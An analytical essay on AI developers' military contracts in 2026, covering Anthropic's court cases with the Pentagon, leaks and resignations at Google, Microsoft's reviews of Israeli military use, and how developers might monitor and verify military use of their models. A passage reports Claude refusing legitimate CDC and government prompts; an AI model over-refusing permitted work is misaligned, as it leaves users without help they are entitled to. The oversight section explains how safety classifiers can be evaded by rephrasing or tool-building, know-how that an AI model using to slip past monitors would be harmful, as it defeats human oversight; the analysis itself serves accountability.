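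Hegseth invoked two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. On August 27 Lin ruled that the government had illegally punished the company for its public criticism and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. She also found that the 2010 law didn't apply to Anthropic because it concerns covert sabotage by an adversary, "not overt, public positions regarding contract terms". Her ruling doesn't require the Pentagon to buy from Anthropic.

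On September 25 the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, ruled 2–1 for the government in case No. 26-1049, which concerned the second law, passed in 2018. *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the majority found the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic rejected a contract term the Pentagon considered essential, not because the company supported more regulation of AI. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas, who took seriously the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations.

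Critics of Lin's ruling make a similar point. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement for the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) argued that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a vital supplier "reserves control over lawful military uses", but agreed with her that the government can't end a court's review just by invoking national security.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes Anthropic's argument that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse,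 2026) predicted that the full court would take the case, because it had reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018.

Neither court had to decide whether Anthropic kept its public commitments, so neither its win in California nor its loss in Washington shows whether it did. The courts agree that Anthropic's terms banned both uses and that the company refused to drop the bans. A rehearing could change who wins but is unlikely to change either point.

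Summaries of the cases can contain small errors that matter. Stanciuc writes that the terms barred "domestic surveillance", while Bot Mutiny quotes the opinion as "mass surveillance of Americans", a much narrower ban. According to the Clearinghouse's summary, the dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, argued that Anthropic did meet the legal definition of a supply chain risk. That would be an odd reason to dissent, so the summary probably left out the word "not".

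### What Anthropic's terms allowed

Lin's order is more informative about Anthropic's military terms than anything on the company's website, and it includes details that contract records couldn't have shown. Those terms contained the two bans "at all times". The firms that supplied Claude to the Pentagon on their own platforms had also agreed to the terms, so Anthropic's rules still applied when Claude was part of another company's product.

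The only exception Anthropic announced in 2024 was for foreign intelligence analysis. By January 2026 the other terms also allowed some intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations, meaning attacks on other people's computer networks. Unless Anthropic announced the later change somewhere, its terms allowed more than it had told the public. The press paid this little attention, perhaps because it doesn't concern either of the two red lines.

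The order also describes how little Anthropic could do about a violation. The limits in its Pentagon terms were purely contractual, and it had no technical way to enforce them. It couldn't see what officials typed into the model, or change or shut down a model after delivery. Claude Gov, the version for national security customers, has a monitor that gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic can't see the scores and the monitor can't block anything. This lack of access supports chief executive Dario Amodei's statement that he didn't know whether Claude had played a part in the airstrike on the schoolchildren.

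Anthropic has some influence before delivery because it trains the model and can make it refuse certain requests. According to Stanciuc, the D.C. Circuit noted that such restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. Lin discusses a 2025 instance in which the ordinary commercial version refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic worked with the agency and other firms to fix the problem.

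The courts' accounts are compatible, because a developer can shape what a model refuses without being able to see how customers use it. The CDC case also suggests an innocent reason for the "minimal refusal rates" request to OpenAI. A model that treats a question about a dangerous disease as a threat is unhelpful to a government scientist who needs the answer. But minimizing refusals could also make a model more willing to help with surveillance, and the released document doesn't show which requests the Pentagon had in mind.

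### Statements under oath

Much of this information comes from declarations, which are written statements that people sign under penalty of perjury and can go to prison for knowingly lying in. The other side can respond with its own evidence, and the judge can compare the two. These checks usually don't apply when an official exaggerates on X.

Hegseth wrote on X that Anthropic's "true objective" was to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". In an unsworn memo on March 2, Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, wrote that the company had demanded "an approval role in the operational decision chain". On March 24 he explained under oath that he was referring to a meeting on December 4, 2025, where Anthropic's leaders had told officials that they would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its red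 lines. That is a far smaller demand than a veto over military operations, and Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had asked for more than its usage policies.

Michael's sworn account is awkward for Anthropic too. In January, Amodei published an essay calling for "bright red lines" on surveillance and autonomous weapons. If Michael is right, the company had been willing a month earlier to consider exceptions to its own red lines. Michael was not neutral, and the exceptions might have been ones that few people would object to, such as shooting down missiles that arrive too fast for a person to react. But Lin also describes this as Anthropic's "offer to permit an exception", and someone who had read only the company's public statements would have thought the lines were absolute.

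Statements under oath can still be wrong. In a declaration on March 17, Michael said it was "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off before or during a military operation. His second declaration, a week later, omitted this claim. The government eventually told the court that Anthropic's real-time access to the model was not its "true concern". Convicting someone of perjury for predicting what another person might do would be very hard, so Michael risked little by making the claim.

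Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector work, swore that the company can't access a model once it is running on the military's systems. The Pentagon could have tested this claim and had a strong motive to disprove it, but offered no evidence against it, so it is about the most reliable statement in the case.

Lin calls many of the facts in her order "undisputed", which means only that the other side didn't produce evidence against them. She didn't investigate them herself. The existence of Anthropic's two bans is well established, because the Pentagon was complaining about them and had no reason to deny that they existed. Ramasamy's claim that government customers "only ever" gave positive feedback on Claude's performance, apart from the talks over restrictions, deserves less trust. It makes his own company look good, and it is hard to reconcile with the refusals that the D.C.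 Circuit described.

### What each side chose to file

In a case like this, the agency certifies an administrative record of the documents it says it relied on. The government's record left out an email that Michael sent Amodei about their contract talks on March 4, the day after Hegseth formally signed the designation. Michael wrote, "I think we are very close here." Anthropic filed the email, and Lin accepted it as further evidence that the official reasons were a pretext, because Michael had just described the company as an "unacceptable national security threat".

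The government added a news article about an internal memo in which Amodei criticized the Pentagon and OpenAI. The article was dated March 4, so it couldn't have influenced a decision Hegseth made the day before.

Anthropic was selective too. It needed to show that it couldn't sabotage Claude, so it filed detailed evidence that it had no control over the model after delivery. That evidence also showed how little the company could do to enforce its red lines. If a shareholder or a customer had sued Anthropic for failing to stop misuse, its lawyers would have had good reason to emphasize its safeguards instead. Its admission that it couldn't see how the military used Claude helped its case, but the admission is more believable because it also hurt the company's reputation for safety.

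Outsiders can still learn more from the record than from either side's press releases. The government filed all of it on the court's public docket, including emails between December and March in which Amodei and Michael traded draft contract language. Outsiders can therefore read how Anthropic worded its proposals instead of relying on labels such as "mass surveillance". The drafts don't show what the military did with Claude, and neither side in the California case had to prove that.

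OpenAI said in a blog post that it can verify that nobody crosses its red lines, but no lawsuit is known to have made it repeat the claim under oath. Google and xAI haven't publicly made such a claim, and neither answered The Intercept's questions about its contract.

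## Leaked documents and accounts from employees

Much of what outsiders know about Google's military work comes from its employees. Some gave reporters internal documents, and others resigned and described what they had seen. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI seem to have had fewer such leaks, but Google has a much larger workforce and a longer history of employee protest, so the number of leaks is a poor measure of a company's conduct.

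### Project Nimbus

In 2021 Google and Amazon won Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract to supply cloud computing to the Israeli government, including its military. Google has defended the contract by saying that it isn't meant for highly sensitive, classified or military work connected with weapons or intelligence, and that Israeli ministries have to follow Google's ordinary terms of service and acceptable use policy. Kent Walker, a senior Google executive, repeated both claims to employees in October 2024.

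The second claim is at least partly wrong, according to The Intercept's *Documents Contradict Google's Claims About Its Project Nimbus Contract With Israel* (2024). The Israeli government's 63-page overview of the contract, which it posted on its public contracting website, provides that "Adjusted Terms of Service" are the only terms that apply. The adjusted terms are confidential, so outsiders can't tell how much looser they are. In a leaked email from December 2020, Edward du Boulay, a company lawyer, warned executives that Google would have to accept a "non negotiable contract" that the government could change on its own.

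The Intercept's *Google Worried It Couldn’t Control How Israel Uses Project Nimbus, Files Reveal* (2025) quotes an internal report from about three months before Google won the contract. In it, Google's staff predicted "very limited visibility" into how Israeli customers would use the software. Google also couldn't restrict which services or information Israel's defense ministry and security agency moved to its cloud. Business for Social Responsibility, a consultancy Google hired, recommended withholding AI tools from the Israeli military, but The Intercept had reported in 2022 that the defense ministry could use Google Cloud's full suite of AI tools.

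A second internal report, written after Google won the contract, reflects slightly better on the company because it confirms that Israel agreed to the acceptable use policy. But Google's staff saw little risk of a violation because a government "should not be posting harmful content itself", which suggests they thought the policy was a rule against things like viruses and pornography. If Google's terms conflicted with Israel's requirements, the interpretation that favored Israel would apply.

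The claim about classified work may be literally true. The internal papers describe Nimbus as covering unclassified work for the defense ministry and the Shin Bet security service, with classified work under a separate contract code-named "Natrolite". Google didn't answer when The Intercept asked whether it was involved in Natrolite. If it was, the claim could easily have misled listeners into thinking that Google did no classified work for these agencies.

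In 2024, Google replied that it had "been very clear about the Nimbus contract" and that nothing had changed. Its spokesperson wouldn't discuss the adjusted terms, and in 2025 the company sent The Intercept the same statement word for word. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, also asked about Nimbus and reports that Google repeatedly promised to respond but had taken no meaningful action more than a year and a half later.

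These papers are good evidence about the contract but reveal little about what Israel did under it. Google's lawyers, policy staff and consultants warned that its services "could be used for, or linked to" human rights violations, according to a New York Times report carried by Deccan Herald, but it was their job to list what might go wrong. The papers' description of the limits on Google's visibility is stronger evidence because it concerns the deal itself. Those limits date from 2020 and 2021, though, and Google may have negotiated better terms since.

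### A support request from Israel

One leak comes closer to showing actual use. The Washington Post's *Google helped Israeli military contractor with AI, whistleblower alleges* (2026) describes a complaint that a former Google employee filed with the Securities and Exchange Commission in August 2025, with internal documents attached. According to the complaint, someone with an Israel Defense Forces email address asked Google's cloud division in July 2024 to help make its Gemini model more reliable at spotting drones, armored vehicles and soldiers in aerial video. Google staff offered suggestions and ran tests. Google's pledge against weapons and surveillance work was still in force at the time.

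Google says it gave standard help-desk advice to an account that spent less than a couple of hundred dollars a month on AI, too little for "any meaningful usage." The Post points out that Google's video-tracking service is free for the first 1,000 minutes and then costs 15 cents a minute. At that price, $200 would cover about 39 hours of footage a month. Gemini's prices may differ, but that budget would be enough for a trial and far too little for an army's regular work.

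The documents show that Google received the request and helped with it. The rest is the complainant's inference. The complainant links the request to CloudEx, an Israeli technology firm, because the sender's name matches that of a CloudEx employee, and alleges that the firm works for the military. The complainant also ties the request to operations in Gaza but cites no specific evidence. Google is probably right about scale, but its staff apparently helped a customer with a military email address find soldiers in video, only months after Google had told the public that its Israeli contract wasn't for military work of that kind.

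### The accounts from Google DeepMind

On April 27, 2026, hundreds of Google employees asked chief executive Sundar Pichai to refuse classified work for the Pentagon. Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026) quotes their warning that AI systems "can centralize power" and "do make mistakes". Google signed its classified deal the same day. The Next Web counted more than 580 signatures, including over 20 from directors and vice presidents, and Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal* put the total at more than 600. A third of the signers withheld their names for fear of retaliation.

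The letter's main argument was that Google can't see what anyone does with its models on a network cut off from the internet. The signers didn't need inside knowledge to make it, and Judge Lin's findings about Claude support it. The number of signatures is only a rough guide to what employees wanted, because Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, signed although he didn't think refusing all classified work was the right line, and other employees may have agreed with the letter but been afraid to sign.

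Turner left over the deal and published a long account in July. He had organized a petition to Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, that about 250 colleagues signed, and had sent DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, a proposal for contract limits and oversight. Throughout March, he writes, senior managers assured him that Google wouldn't sign an "all lawful use" deal. He wrote a memo correctly predicting that it would. No contract or court record would contain those assurances, but Turner avoids quoting private conversations without permission and tells readers they can't verify his descriptions of them.

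Turner knew much less about the contract. He heard about the signing from a group on the messaging app Signal, and he takes the contract's terms from press reports. He says he is guessing that Google runs Gemini for the Pentagon on servers inside a secure military facility. He also guesses that Dean never threatened to resign, because he thinks such a threat would have produced at least some binding limits. That inference is shaky, since Pichai might have refused Dean too.

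The account Sofia Liguori gave when she resigned in October is mainly about her reasons for leaving. She worked on routing electricity more efficiently, which she now calls "building the nice face of the devil" (Breese, 2026, *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza*). She felt hypocritical because people around her discussed AI's benefits without mentioning Nimbus. Biddle reported that after the April deal she used sick leave and holiday to stop working.

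René Mayrhofer, a director of Android platform security, resigned in June. Business Today (2026) quotes his complaint that "none of this is being debated or communicated within the company". But staff were clearly debating it, since one of Turner's posts in a DeepMind discussion channel drew more than 125 heart reactions. Mayrhofer may have meant that executives didn't take part.

| Person | Saw or did directly | Inferred or learned from others |
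|---|---|---|
| Turner | Organized the petition, heard managers' assurances, sent Hassabis the proposal | The contract's terms, how the Pentagon runs Gemini, what Dean did privately |
| Liguori | Worked on power grids, noticed silence about Nimbus | What Israel does with Nimbus, that Google will help kill people |
| Mayrhofer | Noticed no announcement or debate about the deal | That top managers make most such decisions |
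| The SEC complainant | Went through Google's ethics reviews for other projects | That the Israeli request concerned Gaza |

None of the four is known to have worked on the classified contract.

Secondhand reports of resignations need checking too. Business Today wrote that the researcher Andreas Kirsch had cited similar reasons for leaving, but a month later Turner described him as a current DeepMind employee. By late October the BBC had spoken to several people who had resigned from DeepMind or were leaving, according to Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026). Other departures are harder to interpret. Turner welcomed Dean's departure in August as consistent with Dean's 2018 pledge not to support lethal autonomous weapons, but adds that no public information ties it to the Pentagon deal. Hassabis moved from chief executive to chairman the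 same day, and the headline of *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) gives quite different reasons for DeepMind's troubles.

### "Nothing's changed about our principles"

The clearest mismatch in Turner's account comes from a published interview, so it doesn't depend on his memory. The interviewer asked Hassabis whether he had compromised on the promise, made when Google bought DeepMind in 2014, to keep its technology out of military use. Hassabis said no. He said Google had "updated things recently" because the world had become more dangerous, but that "Nothing's changed about our principles". He said the fundamental principle had always been that benefits must substantially outweigh the risk of harm, and that respect for international law and human rights was "all still in there".

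Hassabis's position has some support, since the 2018 principles included a test of benefits against risks alongside the list of work Google wouldn't do. But he co-wrote the February 2025 post that announced the new principles, without the list. Employees had relied on the list because it settled some cases in advance, whereas managers can apply a balancing test differently each time. Turner pointed out the discrepancy to colleagues on his last day. Turner's stronger claim, that Hassabis must have contradicted himself, depends on whether "principles" means the whole document or only its general test.

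### The drone contest Google left

Employees who leak usually want to expose a company that is doing too much defense work, but one 2026 leak showed Google doing less than its public rules allowed. On February 11, Google withdrew from a contest to build software that would turn a commander's spoken orders, such as "left", into instructions for a drone swarm. Its entry, submitted only a few weeks earlier, was among the successful ones. Google officially attributed the withdrawal to a lack of "resourcing" and never announced the ethics review mentioned in records that Bloomberg saw.

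Google's published principles had contained no ban on weapons for a year, so an outsider comparing them with the contest would have seen no reason for Google to leave. Its withdrawal is a real reverse gap, where a company's conduct is stricter than its public commitments. It is a better example than OpenAI's reported refusal of the "minimal refusal rates" clause, because OpenAI had already promised to keep its safeguards. Google had two likely motives for keeping quiet. The Pentagon was then pressing Anthropic to drop its restrictions, and announcing a refusal might have brought similar pressure on Google. It would also have led employees to expect Google to refuse next time, and Desai thinks organizations leave their restrictions unwritten to avoid that kind of expectation.

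The records don't prove that the review decided the matter, and Google may also have been short of engineers. Google's restraint was also narrow, since two and a half months later it gave the Pentagon a general-purpose model for "any lawful government purpose", with no veto over its use. Still, the episode is evidence that Google's review can stop a project. Turner, who had spent months on this subject, wrote that Google "apparently" has an ethics review with real power, so he seems to have learned of it from the news.

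### Who speaks, and what the law allows

Most people who speak publicly about military work object to it. Colleagues who thought the April deal was reasonable had little reason to write essays about it, and those who objected but needed the salary often kept quiet. Google fired more than 50 workers after sit-in protests over its Israeli contract in April 2024, according to a group representing them. Turner left without another job, which is good evidence that he believes his account but doesn't make his guesses any more accurate. The 600 signatures don't show what most staff think at a company with well over 100,000 employees. UK staff at DeepMind also voted to unionize (Nolan, 2026, *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*), so the objections there went beyond a few individuals.

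American whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report lawbreaking to an official body. Breaking a voluntary commitment is usually legal, so an employee who gives a newspaper proof of a breach has little protection. The SEC complaint avoids this problem by alleging that Google misled investors when it contradicted its published policies. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act bars publicly traded companies from punishing staff who report suspected securities fraud to managers, federal agencies or Congress. An SEC rule also bars companies from using confidentiality agreements to stop people from contacting the commission.

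A separate law protects employees of defense contractors who tell managers, inspectors general or Congress, among others, about abuse of authority, lawbreaking connected with a contract or a serious danger to public safety. It doesn't protect leaks to the press, and it makes an exception for intelligence agencies. Because it refers to contracts and grants, someone working under an Other Transaction agreement might first have to argue that it applies.

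Newer AI laws add little protection. A California law in force since January 2026 protects employees who manage safety risks at the largest developers if they report a catastrophic danger to the authorities or their managers. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity by the federal government, which is what "any lawful use" contracts permit. European Union rules protect people who report breaches of the AI Act, but the Act exempts purely military systems. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which US Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would also cover reports of serious dangers that break no law.

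DeepMind is based in London, so British law applies to its staff there. The law protects workers who disclose information that they reasonably believe shows a crime, a breach of a legal duty or a danger to someone's safety, with stricter conditions if they go to the press. A former DeepMind engineer is now relying on it. He had handed out flyers saying that Google provides military AI "to forces committing genocide" and emailed colleagues about Google dropping its weapons pledge. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reports that he considers this whistleblowing and says Google pushed him out, which Google disputes. His case may depend on whether his flyers disclosed information or only expressed an opinion.

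Ordinary confidentiality agreements cover trade secrets, unreleased products and customers' terms, and usually still apply after someone leaves. Until May 2024, OpenAI's exit agreements also barred former staff from criticizing the company, and those who refused to sign risked losing shares they had already earned. In July 2024, Anthropic acknowledged that some of its severance agreements contained similar clauses, and said it wouldn't enforce them against people raising safety concerns. Breese reported in November 2026 that Liguori had helped force Google to reverse course on gagging former staff. Silence from people who left these companies earlier is therefore weak evidence that they saw nothing wrong.

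Security clearances are far stricter. In the United States, people who receive one sign a nondisclosure agreement that normally binds them for life, and they can go to prison for passing classified defense information to a reporter, even to expose wrongdoing. They may complain to an inspector general or, by set procedures, to the congressional intelligence committees, but the public may never hear of it. Outsiders therefore can't treat the silence of cleared employees as evidence that a company is keeping its commitments. The Nimbus papers describe a similar barrier inside Google, where a "Classified Team" of Israeli employees with clearances receives information from Israel that they can't share with the company.

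## Company reviews and outside checks of military use

Employees with clearances may know whether an army is following a company's rules, but they can't tell the public. The company itself can investigate and publish its findings. Microsoft did this twice in 2025, four months apart, over the Israeli military's use of its products, and the two sets of findings were quite different.

### Microsoft's two reviews

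After press reports and staff protests about its sales to Israel's military, Microsoft (2025) announced on May 15 that it had reviewed the matter internally and hired an outside firm, which it didn't name, to gather more facts. The reviewers interviewed dozens of employees and read documents. Microsoft said it had found no evidence that anyone had used its Azure cloud service or its AI to target or harm people in Gaza, or that Israel's defense ministry had broken Microsoft's terms.

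In the same statement, Microsoft said that it can't see how customers use software on their own servers, or what the ministry does on other companies' clouds, so its reviews covered neither. "No evidence" therefore meant only that the reviews had found none in the interviews and documents. Associated Press reporters Biesecker, Burke and Mednick (2025) noted that the blog post was unsigned.

On August 6, the Guardian and two Israeli outlets reported that Unit 8200, Israel's rough equivalent of the NSA, was storing recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud. +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians* drew on leaked Microsoft documents and 11 sources from Microsoft and Israeli intelligence. The documents suggested that Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data, equal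 to roughly 200 million hours of audio, but did not show how much of it belonged to Unit 8200. Three intelligence sources said the unit had used the recordings to plan deadly airstrikes in Gaza. Several sources also said the project had saved Israeli lives by preventing attacks.

A Microsoft spokesperson replied that the company had never known about the surveillance, and cited its outside review. After the story came out, the Israeli military said Microsoft had never worked with it on storing or processing data. This denial was hard to believe, because Microsoft had said in May that it supplied the defense ministry with cloud services.

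On August 15 Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling to investigate again, with technical help from a consulting firm. Six weeks later Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, announced in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of the ministry. The reviewers had looked only at Microsoft's own business records, such as accounts, emails and internal messages. They did not open the ministry's files, because Microsoft promises customers not to do so in this kind of investigation.

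The records showed that the ministry was using AI services and Azure storage in the Netherlands, which Smith said supported "elements of" the Guardian's reporting. An Associated Press story carried by SecurityWeek said the review had determined that Microsoft's products were helping to carry out mass surveillance. Microsoft's evidence doesn't quite establish that, since nobody on its side had listened to a recording. The only information about what the files contained comes from the journalists' sources.

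Microsoft probably already had the storage records in May, because the unit had reportedly been using Azure since 2022. By August, though, outsiders had told the reviewers where to look. Smith thanked the Guardian for this and said some of the newspaper's sources had information that Microsoft couldn't get without breaking its privacy promises. Arab News, citing the Guardian, reported that the May review's conclusion rested on assurances from Microsoft's staff in Israel, and that executives at headquarters came to suspect some of them had hidden details.

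Microsoft chose and paid the reviewers both times, so the conflict of interest that corrupted the Gujarat pollution audits can't by itself explain why the second answer differed from the first. It may still explain why Microsoft accepted the first answer so readily.

Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy* reported in May 2026 that Alon Haimovich, the head of Microsoft Israel, was leaving after an investigation into whether local managers had been open with headquarters about the ministry's use of Microsoft's systems. Several managers in the Israeli office's governance department also left. Investigators had looked at military units besides 8200. Microsoft declined to comment on the report.

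On June 4, Microsoft closed the inquiry with its *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*. It said Covington's factual findings hadn't changed and announced five follow-up steps, including stricter checks before it signs national security contracts and an anonymous channel for employees' concerns. Microsoft didn't mention the departures in Israel, as The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation into Israel's military use* (2026) pointed out. One step concerns how Microsoft oversees employees who hold security clearances from foreign governments, according to Davies and Abraham's *Microsoft announces it will expand human rights governance and accountability measures* (2026). That suggests divided loyalties were part of the problem, though Microsoft didn't say so. Covington's report is still private, although EFF and four other groups asked Microsoft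 in May to release the findings.

Microsoft did enforce its rule, and few companies have publicly cut off a military customer. But the ministry apparently planned to move the data to a competitor's cloud, so the surveillance may have continued elsewhere. The Yeshiva World's *Evidence at Risk* (2026) also reported in October that the restrictions were complicating an American prosecution. The defendant, whom prosecutors accuse of joining the October 7 attacks, has asked the court to stop prosecutors from authenticating six recordings that are evidence against him.

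### What a developer can see

Microsoft hosted the ministry's files and chose not to open them. AI developers may not have that choice, depending on where their models run.

In an ordinary cloud deployment, requests go to servers that the developer or its cloud partner runs. The developer can run requests and answers through classifiers, programs that score text for signs of a forbidden use, and then block an answer or suspend the account. But it may have promised the customer not to keep or read the text.

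A classified network is separate from the public internet, but it can still be a cloud, since companies such as Amazon run data centers for secret work. Outsiders therefore need to know more than whether a model runs in a cloud. They need to know who runs the software around it and whether any record of its use reaches the developer. Claude ran in a classified cloud, and Anthropic couldn't see the prompts. AI News' *Anthropic denies it could sabotage AI tools during war* (2026) reported that Anthropic could send updates only with the approval of the government and the cloud provider. OpenAI says it runs its own safety stack on the classified network and has cleared staff there. If so, it can see much more than Anthropic could. OpenAI's uncleared employees can't read flagged requests, though, so most of the people who could improve a classifier may never see its mistakes.

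A device cut off from its network, such as a laptop in a bunker or a drone out of radio contact, runs its own copy of the model, so the developer learns only what the customer tells it.

| Where the model runs | What the developer can see | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's own cloud | Accounts, volumes and requests, unless it has promised not to look | A request or a whole account |
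| Customer's building, with a connection kept open | The same, while the customer keeps the connection open | The same, while the connection lasts |
| Classified cloud that others run | Nothing, in Anthropic's case | Nothing after delivery, though it can train the next version differently |
| Classified cloud where the developer runs the safety stack | Requests and answers, through cleared staff | A request, if the government tolerates it |
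| Device cut off from its network | Nothing | Nothing, unless the license or software expires |

### Can OpenAI verify its own red lines?

OpenAI says this arrangement lets it "independently verify" that nobody crosses its red lines. "Independently" can only mean without relying on the Pentagon's assurances, because the Pentagon is OpenAI's customer.

The claim has merit. Tillipman, who is very critical of the contract, thinks the safety stack may be its most meaningful protection, because a filter can stop a forbidden use as it happens. Transformer's *OpenAI's Pentagon red lines are a mirage* suggested that the stack may be OpenAI's strongest argument, after two of the company's staff couldn't say which clause banned bulk analysis of data.

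Windows on Theory's *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend* (2026), a blog post by the OpenAI researcher Boaz Barak, makes the best case for relying on a company's safety stack. Barak concedes that no safety stack is perfect, but argues that mass surveillance would take so many requests that an imperfect one could still detect it. The arithmetic supports this if a filter's misses are independent. If the filter catches only 1% of forbidden requests and an agency makes 1,000 of them, the chance that all of them get through is about 1 in 23,000.

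But the misses wouldn't be independent. If the filter misclassifies one request because an analyst phrased it as routine translation, it will probably misclassify the next 999 as well. An analyst could also ask the model to write a program that matches names across millions of records, then run the program without the model. That might take one request, which would look much like ordinary database work. Barak's argument is therefore strong for an agency that feeds every intercepted message to the model, but much weaker for one that uses the model to build its tools.

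False alarms are another difficulty. Suppose the military sends a million requests, 100 of them forbidden, and the filter catches 90 of those but also flags 1% of the permitted requests. OpenAI's cleared staff would have about 10,000 flags to read, and fewer than one in 100 would be a real violation.

Some of the red lines also depend on facts that never appear in a request. The contract forbids "intentional" surveillance of Americans, but a classifier can't detect an analyst's intent and may not be able to determine whether the person behind a phone number is American. It also can't detect how carefully an officer checks a list of targets. The Decoder describes reports about Lavender, an Israeli system that marked people as suspected militants, in which one source said staff often spent about 20 seconds on each person. The Israeli military denies that the system was an automated kill list.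 A developer hosting a similar system would see the names it produced but have no record of how long staff spent on each one. OpenAI's engineers might notice such haste if they worked in the same headquarters and officers let them watch.

Outsiders can't check any of this. They can test ChatGPT, but the models and filters on the classified network may behave differently, and the government blacked out the contract's section on system oversight. Barak wrote in March that it was too soon to know whether the safeguards were enough. OpenAI doesn't seem to have published any results since then, such as how many requests its classifiers flagged or how many forbidden ones they missed in tests. Without test results, outsiders can't tell whether a company's filters caught nothing because they didn't work or because the customer followed the rules.

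OpenAI could publish better evidence without describing any missions. Cleared testers could submit forbidden requests without warning the staff who review flags, and the company could release the share that the reviewers caught. The Pentagon would have to agree to this, and it would also have a say in what happened after a real violation, because the proof would consist of classified prompts.

### Officials with access

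The Pentagon's inspector general can read classified records and interview officials, and in 2022 published an evaluation of how the department had managed its Project Maven contracts. An inspector general checks the government against laws, policies and contracts, not against limits that appear only on a company's website. If a company gets its limits into the contract, the inspector general can check whether the government followed them, even if the company could never enforce them itself.

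The defense secretary can halt an audit by the Pentagon's inspector general on national security grounds, though the inspector general must then notify Congress. President Trump fired the Pentagon's inspector general and more than a dozen other inspectors general in January 2025, which may have made their successors more cautious.

Inspectors general can report on misuse without revealing secrets. In 2013 the NSA's inspector general told Senator Chuck Grassley in an unclassified letter that staff had deliberately misused the agency's surveillance powers in 12 cases since 2003, some of them to spy on lovers. No AI developer has published nearly as much about its military customers. The count included only the cases the agency discovered, however, and some of those came to light only because the person confessed.

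GAO often publishes an unclassified version of a classified report. The law generally requires larger prototype agreements, the type that AI developers signed in 2025, to let GAO examine the companies' records, with exceptions for firms that haven't recently accepted government audits. Officials can also waive the requirement. GAO can't sue to obtain some foreign intelligence records, so it would have more trouble checking a ban on surveillance than a ban on certain weapons.

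Congressional committees can hold closed hearings and issue subpoenas. The Pentagon must tell the defense committees within 30 days if it changes its directive on autonomous weapons, and must report to them each year through 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed. These requirements matter for OpenAI's contract because it relies on the directive. But the majority party controls subpoenas, so in 2026 Senator Warren, a Democrat in a Republican Senate, could only ask for the contracts. Tucker (2026), in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*, reported in August that lawmakers were attacking the administration's "ad-hoc" AI strategy while it worked with companies on secret safety measures.

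Pentagon auditors and security inspectors already visit contractors, but they check costs and the protection of secrets. A private auditor would need a clearance and the government's agreement that the work required access, and officials could withdraw either. The Pentagon could therefore block its own inspector, much as the plants in Gujarat could. In Britain, a public body inspects how the intelligence agencies use intrusive powers. Its head, the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, must be a serving or retired senior judge and publishes a yearly report that discloses serious errors.

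### Turner's proposal to count overrides

In *A red line and oversight Framework for government AI contracts*, Turner, the former DeepMind researcher, sets out a check that a company could set up without waiting for Congress. It has two rules. The company's AI may not help select and attack targets unless a person exercises real judgment over each attack, and it may not turn bulk data into profiles of people whom nobody had a specific reason to investigate.

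A seven-member body would judge contracts against these rules. At least four members would come from AI research and two from teams that work on defense or government sales. Members from those teams would sit out reviews of their own deals. Two or three members would hold top-secret clearances and give the others unclassified summaries. The body would have ten working days to review a risky contract before the company signs it, and could extend the review by ten more.

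The body would have no power to block a contract. If it found one non-compliant, the chief scientist or chief executive could go ahead anyway but would have to explain why in writing. Each year, the company's AI staff would receive a report of how many times this had happened. To abolish the body, managers would have to give those employees 30 days' notice and disclose any unresolved findings. Turner had watched Google drop its list of forbidden work in 2025 and wanted to prevent a quiet repeal.

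The rules also cover the 20-second problem, in which a system recommends targets too fast for anyone to evaluate them properly. Such a system fails even if a person approves each target. Where the government wants "all lawful use" terms, the company would demand the legal memos that justify the intended uses, and a neutral auditor acceptable to both sides would verify compliance. Uses that raise either issue would have to run where the company can monitor them and suspend service within 72 hours. On networks the company can't see, it would supply only narrow models, such as translation models, with one-year licenses.

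The main weakness for outsiders is that the report goes to employees, so the public would learn the count only if somebody leaked it or the company published it. Turner also made the body's deliberations and findings subject to attorney-client privilege, so that the company could withhold them from people who sued it but reveal them when they helped its defense. That was probably a sensible way to win over Google's lawyers, but it would let the company release only the flattering findings.

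Zero overrides would also be harder to interpret than several. Five would be strong evidence that managers had put contracts ahead of the rules, but zero could mean either that every contract complied or that the members had learned which findings were unwelcome. Turner tried to protect the members with fixed terms, a guaranteed budget and a ban on retaliation, but the chief scientist would appoint them and could remove them by giving a written explanation.

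The government could also obstruct the scheme by rejecting every auditor the company suggested. Turner doesn't say what would happen then, or who would pay the auditor. Turner argues that the members' unclassified summaries would belong to the company, but the Pentagon might disagree and could revoke a member's clearance. The power to suspend service could also conflict with Trump's June memorandum against companies disabling military systems.

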